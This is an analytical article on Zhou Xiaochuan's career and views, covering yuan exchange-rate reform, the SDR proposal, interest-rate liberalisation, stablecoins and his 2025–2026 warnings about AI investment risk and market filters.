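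The scale was unusual even for Asia. Between 2003 and 2007 the PBOC raised reserve requirements 15 times and locked up about 3.4 trillion yuan, according to research by Yi Gang, who later succeeded Zhou, cited by Central Banking. From 2006 it also made selected banks buy its bills at below-market yields, which passed part of the cost to them. The banks could bear this more easily because the government capped the interest they paid depositors. Even so, some estimates put the PBOC's net loss above $30 billion a year.

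### The change of July 2005

Zhou wanted a more flexible exchange rate mainly because the peg left him little control over the money supply. Stephen Bell and Hui Feng, who wrote a history of the PBOC, describe the other ministries as "lukewarm at best". The finance ministry feared that a stronger yuan would make it harder for regional governments to repay their loans, and others worried about exporters and about farmers facing cheaper imported food.

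On 21 July 2005 the PBOC ended the yuan's peg to the dollar. Its announcement, which Xu (2005) reprinted in *China abolishes yuan-dollar peg, adopts floating rate*, included the words "with authorization of the State Council". The yuan rose from 8.28 to 8.11 per dollar, a gain that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2005) put at 2.1%. The PBOC had reportedly wanted 4–5%. After the change, the PBOC set the rate with reference to a basket of currencies. According to Ogawa's *The Revaluation of the Yuan and China's Exchange Rate System Reforms*, Zhou disclosed that the main currencies were the dollar, the euro, the yen and the Korean won.

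| Date | Exchange-rate arrangement |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | Peg ends; yuan may move 0.3% a day either side of a midpoint |
| 2007 | Band widens to 0.5% |
| 2008 to mid-2010 | De facto peg to the dollar |
| April 2012 | Band widens to 1% |
| March 2014 | Band widens to 2% |
| August 2015 | New rule ties the midpoint to the previous day's close |

The band limited how far the yuan could move from its midpoint each day. At a midpoint of 8.11, a band of 0.3% let it trade between about 8.09 and 8.13. But the PBOC set the midpoint each morning, so it could still decide where the yuan went over a month, however wide the band.

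The small first step also had a drawback that the PBOC had foreseen. Investors who thought the yuan was still too cheap had good reason to bring money in and wait for the next rise. These inflows forced the bank to buy more dollars, and inflation reached 8.7% in early 2008. The PBOC raised interest rates six times in 2007, but this was an awkward remedy for inflation because higher rates made the yuan even more attractive.

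Then the global financial crisis hit exports, and China went back to holding the yuan steady against the dollar. In March 2010 Zhou called this "a special measure" that would end "sooner or later". China ended it that summer, without another one-off rise in the yuan.

### An alternative to the dollar

During this second peg, on 23 March 2009, Zhou published his best-known essay, *Reform the International Monetary System*. It concerns a problem that the economist Robert Triffin had identified decades earlier. Other countries hold dollars as reserves, so the world needs a growing supply of them. If the United States restrains that supply to control inflation at home, the world runs short. If it supplies dollars freely to stimulate its own economy, the world has too many and they may lose value. Zhou concluded that no country can meet both its own needs and the world's with one currency, and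 that repeated crises were the inevitable result.

His long-term answer was a "super-sovereign" reserve currency belonging to no country, like the "bancor" that John Maynard Keynes had proposed in the 1940s and tied to 30 commodities. In the nearer term, he proposed greater use of the Special Drawing Right (SDR), the IMF's reserve asset. The IMF would issue more SDRs and widen the basket of currencies behind them. At the time, only governments and international institutions could use SDRs, so he proposed a settlement system that would let people exchange them for ordinary money. Companies could also price goods and keep accounts in SDRs, and countries could place part of their reserves in an SDR fund run by the IMF.

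That last proposal would have suited a country with more dollars than it wanted. China had also caused some of the problem itself. Zhou complained that the United States could not correct its trade imbalance through the exchange rate because so many other currencies followed the dollar, and the yuan was then one of them.

President Barack Obama saw no need for a global currency, according to Beijing Review's *US 'Has to Clean up Dollar Sess'* (2009). Economists had more specific objections. McCallum (2009) argued that the SDR "is actually not a currency at all", because nobody can spend it or exchange it for money they can spend except through the IMF's arrangements between governments. Barry Eichengreen pointed out in Project Syndicate's *Commercialize the SDR* that the IMF would have to become more like a global central bank, ready to lend in a crisis. Eichengreen's objection is harder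 to meet. Private users might adopt the SDR in time if the settlement system worked, but governments would have to give the IMF real monetary power, and Zhou did not explain why they would.

Fred Bergsten noted in RealClearWorld's *Give Beijing's Currency Idea a Chance* (2009) that several Asian countries, Brazil and Russia had backed the proposal, and that the G20 had just agreed to issue $250 billion of new SDRs. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that China also had a domestic motive, because Chinese critics might more readily accept a larger contribution to the IMF if it came in SDRs rather than dollars.

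In November 2015 the IMF's board agreed to add the yuan to the SDR basket, even though China still restricted flows of capital. The yuan joined in October 2016 with a weight of 10.92%. This was a diplomatic success for Zhou, but it made the yuan one more national reserve currency, which was not what he had called for in 2009. Reserve managers were also slow to buy it. Caixin reported that a year after it joined, the yuan made up 1.1% of the world's allocated reserves, compared with 63.5% for the dollar.

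### Freeing interest rates

China's government had long set a minimum for the interest rates banks charged borrowers and a maximum for the rates they paid depositors. The gap guaranteed the banks a profit and gave them little reason to risk lending to private companies when they could lend safely to state enterprises. Savers, meanwhile, looked for higher returns than deposits offered.

Many savers found higher returns in wealth management products. If deposit rates were capped at 3%, for example, a bank might offer 5% on such a product and pass the money to a property developer, keeping the deal off its balance sheet. Savers assumed that the bank would cover any losses, though it had set aside no capital for them.

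According to the PBOC's *Supplement to the China Monetary Policy Report*, interest rate reform followed a strategy from the Party and the State Council, starting with the money and bond markets and then moving to loans and deposits. The PBOC removed the floor on lending rates in 2013 and the formal ceiling on deposit rates in 2015, but it kept an informal ceiling. Under official guidance and a "self-disciplinary" agreement among the banks, deposit rates could not go more than 50% above the benchmark, so a benchmark of 2% meant a limit of 3%.

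Deposit insurance also began in 2015 and covered up to 500,000 yuan per depositor at each bank. It was needed alongside the other changes because once banks can compete for deposits, a weak bank may offer the highest rate to survive, and the state needs a way to let that bank fail without ruining ordinary savers. But because some limit on deposit rates remained, the PBOC still could not count on a change in its own rates reaching savers in full.

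### August 2015

On 11 August 2015 the PBOC changed how it set the yuan's midpoint, which until then had often differed from the market rate. NAFMII (2015), the association for China's interbank market, explained that the dealers whose quotes were used to calculate the midpoint now had to refer to the previous day's closing rate, along with supply and demand and the movements of other major currencies.

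The first midpoint under this rule was 1.9% weaker, a record change. The PBOC cited the gap between the midpoint and the market, and the yuan's rise against the currencies of China's trading partners. Oxford Analytica's *Renminbi market liberalisation gets closer* put that rise at 18.9% since mid-2014, after adjusting for inflation. The yuan had followed a strong dollar upwards while the euro and the yen fell. The next day the midpoint dropped another 1.6%, to 6.3306 per dollar, as Shine reported in *Chinese yuan extends sharp fall, long-term depreciation unlikely*. By 27 August it stood at 6.41, a four-year low.

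The IMF called the new rule "a welcome step", but many investors saw a devaluation and expected more. They did so partly because, under the rule, if traders pushed the yuan to the bottom of its 2% band one day, the next day's band would start from there. Only the central bank could stop such repeated falls, by selling dollars before the close. Yi Gang, by then a deputy governor, said on 13 August that reports of a planned 10% depreciation were "completely baseless", according to Xinhua (2015).

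Zhou said almost nothing in public between a G20 meeting in September 2015 and February 2016, when he gave a long interview to Caixin. Scott Kennedy, in CSIS's *Not Your Average Zhou*, mentioned two possible reasons for the silence, though he had no proof of either. Zhou might have been showing his displeasure at the government's massive stock purchases that summer, or his standing might have suffered because he had pushed the currency reforms to get the yuan into the SDR.

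In the interview, which ChinaFile published in English, Zhou argued that nothing in the economy called for a weaker yuan. Inflation was 1.4%, and China had a goods trade surplus of $598 billion in 2015. He distinguished capital outflows from capital flight. Chinese companies owed foreigners over $800 billion in 2014, and he said it was sensible for them to repay dollar debts before the dollar rose further, after which the outflow would end. He admitted that some wealthy people were moving money out because they feared for their property, but thought the sums were small.

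The debt explanation is plausible, but it partly weakens the trade explanation. Repaying three-quarters of that debt would take as many dollars as the year's entire goods surplus had brought in, so a trade surplus could not by itself keep the yuan from falling. Kennedy also found Zhou's definition of the right exchange rate circular, because the rate could be stable only near its equilibrium, and people would pay attention to equilibrium only if the rate was stable.

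Zhou was least convincing about capital controls. He said they rarely work in an open economy and are less effective against outflows than inflows, but the PBOC tightened them that same year as money left the country. By June, the South China Morning Post judged that China had largely calmed worries about the yuan. It is difficult to say whether this was more because companies were repaying their debts or because officials were making it harder to move money out.

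He also defended the bank's silence, saying it was "neither God nor a magician" and would no more reveal its plans to speculators than a chess player would announce the next move. This is reasonable during a speculative attack, but it is a weak justification for the bank's silence in August, when the PBOC had chosen the date itself and most of the people it confused were not speculators.

### Plans for a digital yuan

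In the same interview, Zhou gave an early outline of China's digital currency. He wanted the central bank to issue it as legal tender and distribute it through the commercial banks, as it did with cash. The main aim was to replace notes and coins with something cheaper to circulate. Payments would be private, but the authorities would still be able to investigate crime, and he acknowledged that the choice of technology would depend on the weight given to each. He gave no timetable, but he expected cash and digital money to coexist for a long time, since China had taken about ten years to replace one version of its banknotes with another. The digital yuan's legal status was still unclear in 2026, when a draft revision of the central bank law proposed to clarify it, according to Xinhua's *China mulls revising central bank law to improve macro-prudential framework* (2026).

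### Debt and the "Minsky moment"

In 2008 China's leaders responded to the global financial crisis with a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, much of which reached the economy as credit. Shadow banking, or lending outside the banks' regulated books, grew quickly in the following years. Separate regulators for banks, insurers and securities firms each saw only part of it.

Zhou's response was macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable, not only each bank. From 2011 the PBOC calculated how much each bank ought to lend, given its capital and the state of the economy, and used reserve requirements to reward or penalise it. Some people called this the old system of loan quotas under a new name, but Zhou disagreed, because a bank with more capital could lend more. Reviewing Bell and Feng's book in *Finance & Development* in 2013, the IMF economist James Walsh wrote that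 targets for the quantity of credit were common in countries with a lot of money in their banks, but that they also showed how tightly China still controlled its financial system.

Zhou reportedly wanted to go further and merge the three regulators into the PBOC. In 2017 the government instead set up a coordinating committee under the State Council and put its office in the PBOC.

In October 2017, during the Party congress, Zhou told reporters that China had to guard against a "Minsky moment". The term, named after the economist Hyman Minsky, means a sudden collapse in asset prices after a long build-up of debt. Zhou said that too much optimism in good times could lead to "a sharp correction". Five months later, at his last press conference as governor, he said that the growth of debt had stabilised and pointed out that the money supply was growing more slowly than GDP. By this measure the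 debt burden had stopped getting heavier, though borrowers might still be unable to repay what they already owed.

Logan Wright argues in Rhodium Group's *China's next central bank chief will owe a debt to Zhou Xiaochuan* that Zhou handled a weak position very skilfully. The 2005 revaluation supports this, since he won a change that most ministries did not want. A less flattering view is that credit risk built up for years while he was governor. Andy Rothman, an investment strategist, told Caixin that easier credit had greatly helped private business under Zhou, but that regulations came "after risks appeared".

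Zhou's limited power is a good excuse for the stimulus, which he had no authority to refuse, and for the gaps between regulators, which he tried to close. It is a weaker excuse for the interbank lending and bond markets, which the law put under the PBOC. In his IMF lecture, a little over a year before the warning, he had also answered critics of China's credit growth and shadow banking by saying that these were problems only in comparison with other emerging economies.

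## Forums, think tanks and public statements since 2018

Zhou was 70 when he left the PBOC in March 2018. Since then he has argued for policies mainly through conferences, academic societies and think tanks, without the power to adopt them. The table gives the latest date for which a biography or press report places him in each post.

| Body | What it does | Zhou's role |
|---|---|---|
| Boao Forum for Asia | Holds a yearly conference of officials and executives in Hainan province | Vice chairman and China's chief representative (March 2025) |
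| China Society for Finance and Banking | Academic association for the study of finance | President (May 2024) |
| Group of Thirty | International group of senior bankers, officials and academics that publishes reports on finance | Member (May 2024) |
| Chinese Economists 50 Forum | Brings prominent Chinese economists together to discuss policy | Member (May 2024) |

It is unclear how many of these posts he still holds. Chinese newspapers that covered a speech he gave in November 2026 introduced him only by his former offices.

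He has also chaired the International Finance Forum, a conference organisation based in Beijing. In 2018 he and John Thornton, a former president of Goldman Sachs, became co-chairs of the China–US Financial Roundtable, which brought Chinese regulators together with the heads of American banks and investment firms. It first met in Beijing that September, while the two governments were raising tariffs on each other's goods. The roundtable could not commit either government to anything. Its talks were private, so it is hard to tell whether they influenced later decisions.

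Zhou still has considerable standing. Pan Gongsheng, the PBOC's current governor, began his June 2025 speech, *A few observations on global financial governance*, by greeting the guests in order of rank. He named Zhou second, after Shanghai's Party secretary and ahead of the city's mayor and the serving heads of the financial regulators.

Zhou's public statements are recommendations rather than official policy, as two speeches in October 2026 illustrate. On 19 October, according to Xinhua's *Beijing forum calls for open, collaborative, inclusive ecosystem for financial development* (2026), Pan announced that the authorities would create a facility to supply cash during large redemptions involving non-bank institutions. They would also let more institutions use the Standing Lending Facility, through which the PBOC makes short-term loans. The next day, at a different forum, Zhou advised preparing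 tools for a financial crisis.

### Digital money

In November 2018, Zhou warned about technology companies' influence on finance. By the time he retired, private companies had done more than the state to change how Chinese people paid for things. Caixin Global's *Ex-Central Bank Head Warns About Tech's Influence on Finance* (2018) reported that Ant Financial, the payments affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, served more customers than some of the country's largest banks and ran the world's biggest money market fund, with nearly 2 trillion yuan.

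In an article that the PBOC's Wuhan branch put online in December 2019, Zhou argued that finance is essentially an information industry. More than nine-tenths of money consists of numbers in computers, he wrote, and exchanges keep their trading floors mostly as souvenirs or places to hold events. He thought that, among China's four big banks, the ones that had invested well in computing after the Asian crisis had grown faster. He concluded that financial policy should support new technology and tolerate failures, because nobody can know early on which systems will last.

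In October 2024 Zhou spoke about mBridge, a project to let banks in different countries pay each other directly in digital currencies issued by their central banks. The central banks of Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the PBOC's digital currency institute and the Bank for International Settlements had launched it in 2021. Zhou attributed its progress to demand from Asia's fast-growing and increasingly connected economies, according to a list of his earlier statements in the Securities Times' *关于AI投资，周小川最新发声！* ("Zhou Xiaochuan's latest remarks on AI investment"). Such a system could make the yuan, like any other currency on the platform, easier to use abroad.

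He has been much more sceptical of stablecoins, digital tokens that private companies issue and promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. At the Lujiazui Forum in Shanghai in June 2025, he accepted that dollar stablecoins could make payments and remittances more efficient, according to MNI's *Global Coordination Faces Gaps*. But they might also lead people in other countries to use dollars instead of their own currency. The South China Morning Post (2025) reported that he thought this would have many harmful side effects except in a country already in desperate trouble, such as one with very high inflation.

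In mid-July he went further at a closed meeting of the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Beijing think tank. CF40 published his remarks on 27 August. At the time, a growing number of Chinese economists and policy advisers wanted the country to consider using stablecoins, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former PBOC Chief Zhou Pushes Back Against China Stablecoin Idea* (2025).

Zhou worried most that stablecoin issuers would create too much money. In the text of his speech, *A Multi-Dimensional Examination of Stablecoins*, he imagined them asking, "if central banks can print money, why can't we?" He wanted real reserves behind every coin and clear rules on who held those reserves. According to a summary of the speech, he considered both the American GENIUS Act and Hong Kong's Stablecoin Ordinance insufficient, partly because they did not control how coins multiply after issue.

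This can happen even with full reserves. In a hypothetical case, an issuer takes in 100 dollars, creates 100 coins and keeps all the dollars. The buyer lends the coins to a trading platform for interest, and the platform lends 80 of them to a speculator, who spends them on other assets. The buyer still counts on having 100 coins, and whoever sold the assets now has 80, so people believe they own 180 coins when only 100 exist. If the buyer wants all the coins back at once, the platform has only 20, and an inspection of the issuer's reserves alone would not reveal the problem.

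Banks multiply money in much the same way, but they have capital requirements, deposit insurance and a central bank that can lend to them. The example therefore supports stricter rules for platforms more than it supports a ban. According to The Block's *Former China central bank chief challenges need for stablecoin adoption*, Zhou also doubted that China needed stablecoins, since its centralised system was already making progress. That argument is stronger for payments inside China than for payments abroad.

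The official position in October 2025 was close to Zhou's. Pan said that central banks generally treated stablecoins with caution, and promised to let more commercial banks operate the digital yuan (China Daily, 2025). Zhou may have influenced this, but the PBOC had its own reasons to prefer a currency it issues itself.

He had also become less hopeful about the SDR, which he had proposed in 2009 as an alternative to the dollar. At the June 2025 forum he called it a bookkeeping instrument with very limited uses. He said that no institution was responsible for coordinating economic policy around the world and that the American veto at the IMF prevented real consensus. According to Qi (2026), in *Reaching Global Financial Governance Consensus Is Key to Eliminate Fragmentation*, he told the same forum a year later that countries should respond to the fragmenting financial system by narrowing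 their differences and reaching a consensus. This would not remove the veto that he had said stood in the way.

### AI in jobs, banks and supervision

Zhou spoke about the effects of AI on work at a technology forum in Beijing in 2019. He said machines would move more people out of industry, and that some less skilled workers would end up in badly paid jobs even if no machine replaced them. He wanted rules on what AI could do, and taxes to redistribute some of the income, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhou warns that AI will likely increase income inequality* (2019).

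In October 2025, Zhou spoke about AI in banking at the Bund Summit, a yearly conference in Shanghai. He said that people had so far run banks with help from machines, but that in future machines would do most of the work, with people serving as the "customer interfaces" (Chen, 2025, *AI Is Reshaping Global Finance But Isn't Fit to Shape Monetary Policy*). He expected banks to rely on AI for payments, pricing, risk management and marketing, and their staff numbers to change significantly.

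He also saw uses for AI in supervision, such as detecting money laundering. Two American banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Silvergate, collapsed in March 2023 too suddenly for the usual indicators to give a timely warning. Zhou suggested training models on past financial data and less structured data, such as public opinion, to spot trouble earlier. However, banking crises are rare, so a model has few to learn from. A warning that became public could also cause a bank run.

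Supervisors would face another problem when banks themselves used AI, because they expect a bank to be able to explain its models. MNI's *Market Regulators Need To Look At AI Impact* reported Zhou as saying that AI inevitably makes models harder to interpret. He thought regulators would probably have to deal with the models' behavior even where nobody could fully explain it.

Reports differ on how firmly Zhou ruled out AI in monetary policy. According to Chen, he said that AI is not capable of making the decisions, because they depend on steady observation over long periods and AI is best at processing rapid data. MNI reported a milder statement, that AI's effect on monetary policy was not significant "at present", and the Securities Times reported that he wanted more time to study it. The milder version is probably closer to what he meant. His objection applies to a system trained mainly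 on short-term data, but a central bank could train one on decades of slower-moving data.

### The October 2026 warning

Zhou returned to the Bund Summit in 2026. CF40 and Tsinghua University hosted it from 19 to 22 October, according to Yicai's *2026 Bund Summit to Kick Off in Shanghai on Oct. 19* (2026). Zhou spoke about AI at a round table on 20 October, and CGTN, the state broadcaster's English channel, reported his remarks that day in *Former PBOC governor* (2026). Yicai's *China Should Keep Policy Tools in Reserve to Address AI Investment Risks* (2026), published on 22 October, covers the same appearance. Its reporter, Qi Ning, had published a longer account in Chinese the day before.

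In that account, *周小川：有必要储备好政策工具以应对AI投资风险* ("Policy tools should be kept ready for AI investment risks"), Zhou divided AI investment into three kinds: large models and the data centres that train them, applications, and supporting industries such as semiconductors, electricity and liquid cooling. He expected most of the productivity gain to come from applications. He was hopeful about small models that can run in a car or on a phone, and about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. He acknowledged that many people worry distillation infringes intellectual property, but regarded it as building on existing knowledge. The subject was politically sensitive, since China's commerce ministry had rejected American accusations about distillation the month before.

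The English version changes his meaning in two places. In it, he says that all three kinds of investment are safe, but in Chinese the remark follows his mention of the supporting industries, and his reason, that AI will need water and power however it develops, applies only to them. He also said that the failure of part of the investment could cause turmoil, which the English version translates as a "small failure".

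Zhou said that money was pouring into data centres, but that it was questionable how far future models and applications would depend on their computing power. The small models he hoped for could reduce that dependence further, because work done on a phone does not need a data centre. But cheaper AI may lead people to use so much more of it that total demand for computing still rises, and small models made by distillation need a large model to learn from.

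Zhou said that some investments in any new technology fail, and that so much money had gone into AI and its infrastructure that such failures could cause financial turmoil, which could become a crisis. The government would then have to support the economy on a large scale and rescue some financial institutions. He therefore wanted the authorities to study the risk, make plans and have policy tools ready.

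He did not explain how a failed investment can make a lender fail. Suppose a developer borrows 80 to build a data centre that costs 100. If demand disappoints and the centre sells for 50, the lender loses 30, or 37.5% of the loan. A bank with capital of 80 and loans of 1,000, including 200 to such developers, would lose 75 and have capital of only 5 left, even if every other borrower repaid. If the developers had borrowed only 40 per centre, the sales would have repaid the bank in full and the developers' shareholders would have taken the loss. The danger therefore depends on who financed the spending as well as how much was spent.

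By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, though the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, but also about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The fall does not prove Zhou right, because it cost shareholders money, whereas he had warned about the failure of financial institutions. These figures are also American, so they are little help in judging how much Chinese banks have at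 risk.

As rich technology companies spend more on the boom, Alphabet and Meta already have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. This weakens the reasonable objection that such companies can pay for much of the building from their profits, so that failure would hurt their shareholders but leave most banks intact, as the collapse of internet shares did in 2000.

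Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, was more cautious than Zhou about productivity at the same round table. He estimated that AI might account for 0.5 to 1 percentage point of the total growth in American productivity over the past five years, but did not rule out zero, according to Chang (2026), in *周小川、Jason FURMAN等共话AI产生的宏观影响* ("Zhou Xiaochuan, Jason Furman and others discuss AI's macroeconomic effects"). One possible explanation is a "J-curve", in which companies lose productivity while they reorganise their work and gain it only later. If so, Zhou's warning is more pressing, because loans may fall due before the gains arrive.

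Zhou also advised against relying too much on administrative measures to cushion the effects of AI. He wanted prices to adjust and show how the structure of the economy was changing. This is consistent with his arguments since the 1980s, but it is in tension with his call for rescue plans, because lenders who expect a rescue will charge too little for risk and so distort the price of credit. Yicai's editorial *为AI投资搭建好应对风险的制度矩阵* (2026) ("Building a system to handle the risks of AI investment") responded to his warning by calling on the financial industry to turn AI into a risk that markets can manage.

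He said less about jobs than in 2019. He now thought there was no consensus yet on how AI would affect employment and incomes, so people should keep watching. At the same event, Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, proposed using the tax system to encourage companies to employ people. Zhou also said that China and the United States had agreed on the need for a mechanism to manage AI, according to the 21st Century Business Herald's *周小川：AI领域投入失败或引发金融风险 需前置布局政策预案* (2026) ("Failed AI investment may cause financial risks and needs advance planning"). Because the technology changes quickly, he suggested starting with limits on military uses, action against hackers and fraudsters, and protection of privacy.

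### A filter for the stock market

On 14 November 2026 Zhou told a conference on China's capital markets that if households have no suitable way to invest in shares, their savings flow into debt, and high debt can lead to a crisis. He wanted the financial system to hold enough capital to absorb losses, and he wanted markets to direct money to good companies and give investors, especially pension funds, a reasonable return.

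Zhou said that AI might in future improve itself repeatedly, and that the main task would then be to give it the right objective function, the score that it tries to maximise. He had described the central bank's work in similar terms in 2016. The difficulty in both cases is that companies, investors and the government want different things. Zhou said that whether self-improving AI could reconcile these aims was a long-term question.

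Zhou made a more practical proposal, to add a "low-pass filter" to trading. In control engineering, this is a device that lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. Faster computers let people trade so often that prices can stop reflecting how companies are doing, and each rise or fall can lead to further moves in the same direction. The authorities could create such a filter by changing how much traders can earn from speed, how often companies publish information or how exchanges match orders.

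The simplest such filter replaces each price with the average of that price and the one before. If prices alternate between 100 and 104, the average stays at 102 and the jumps disappear. If prices climb steadily from 100 to 102, 104 and 106, the averages are 101, 103 and 105, so the climb remains but appears late. An exchange that matched orders at intervals instead of continuously would have a loosely similar effect. The drawback is that the filter smooths pointless jumps and reactions to important news alike, so prices reflect the news late. If data centres turned out to be worth much less than investors had paid, prices in a filtered market would take longer to show it.
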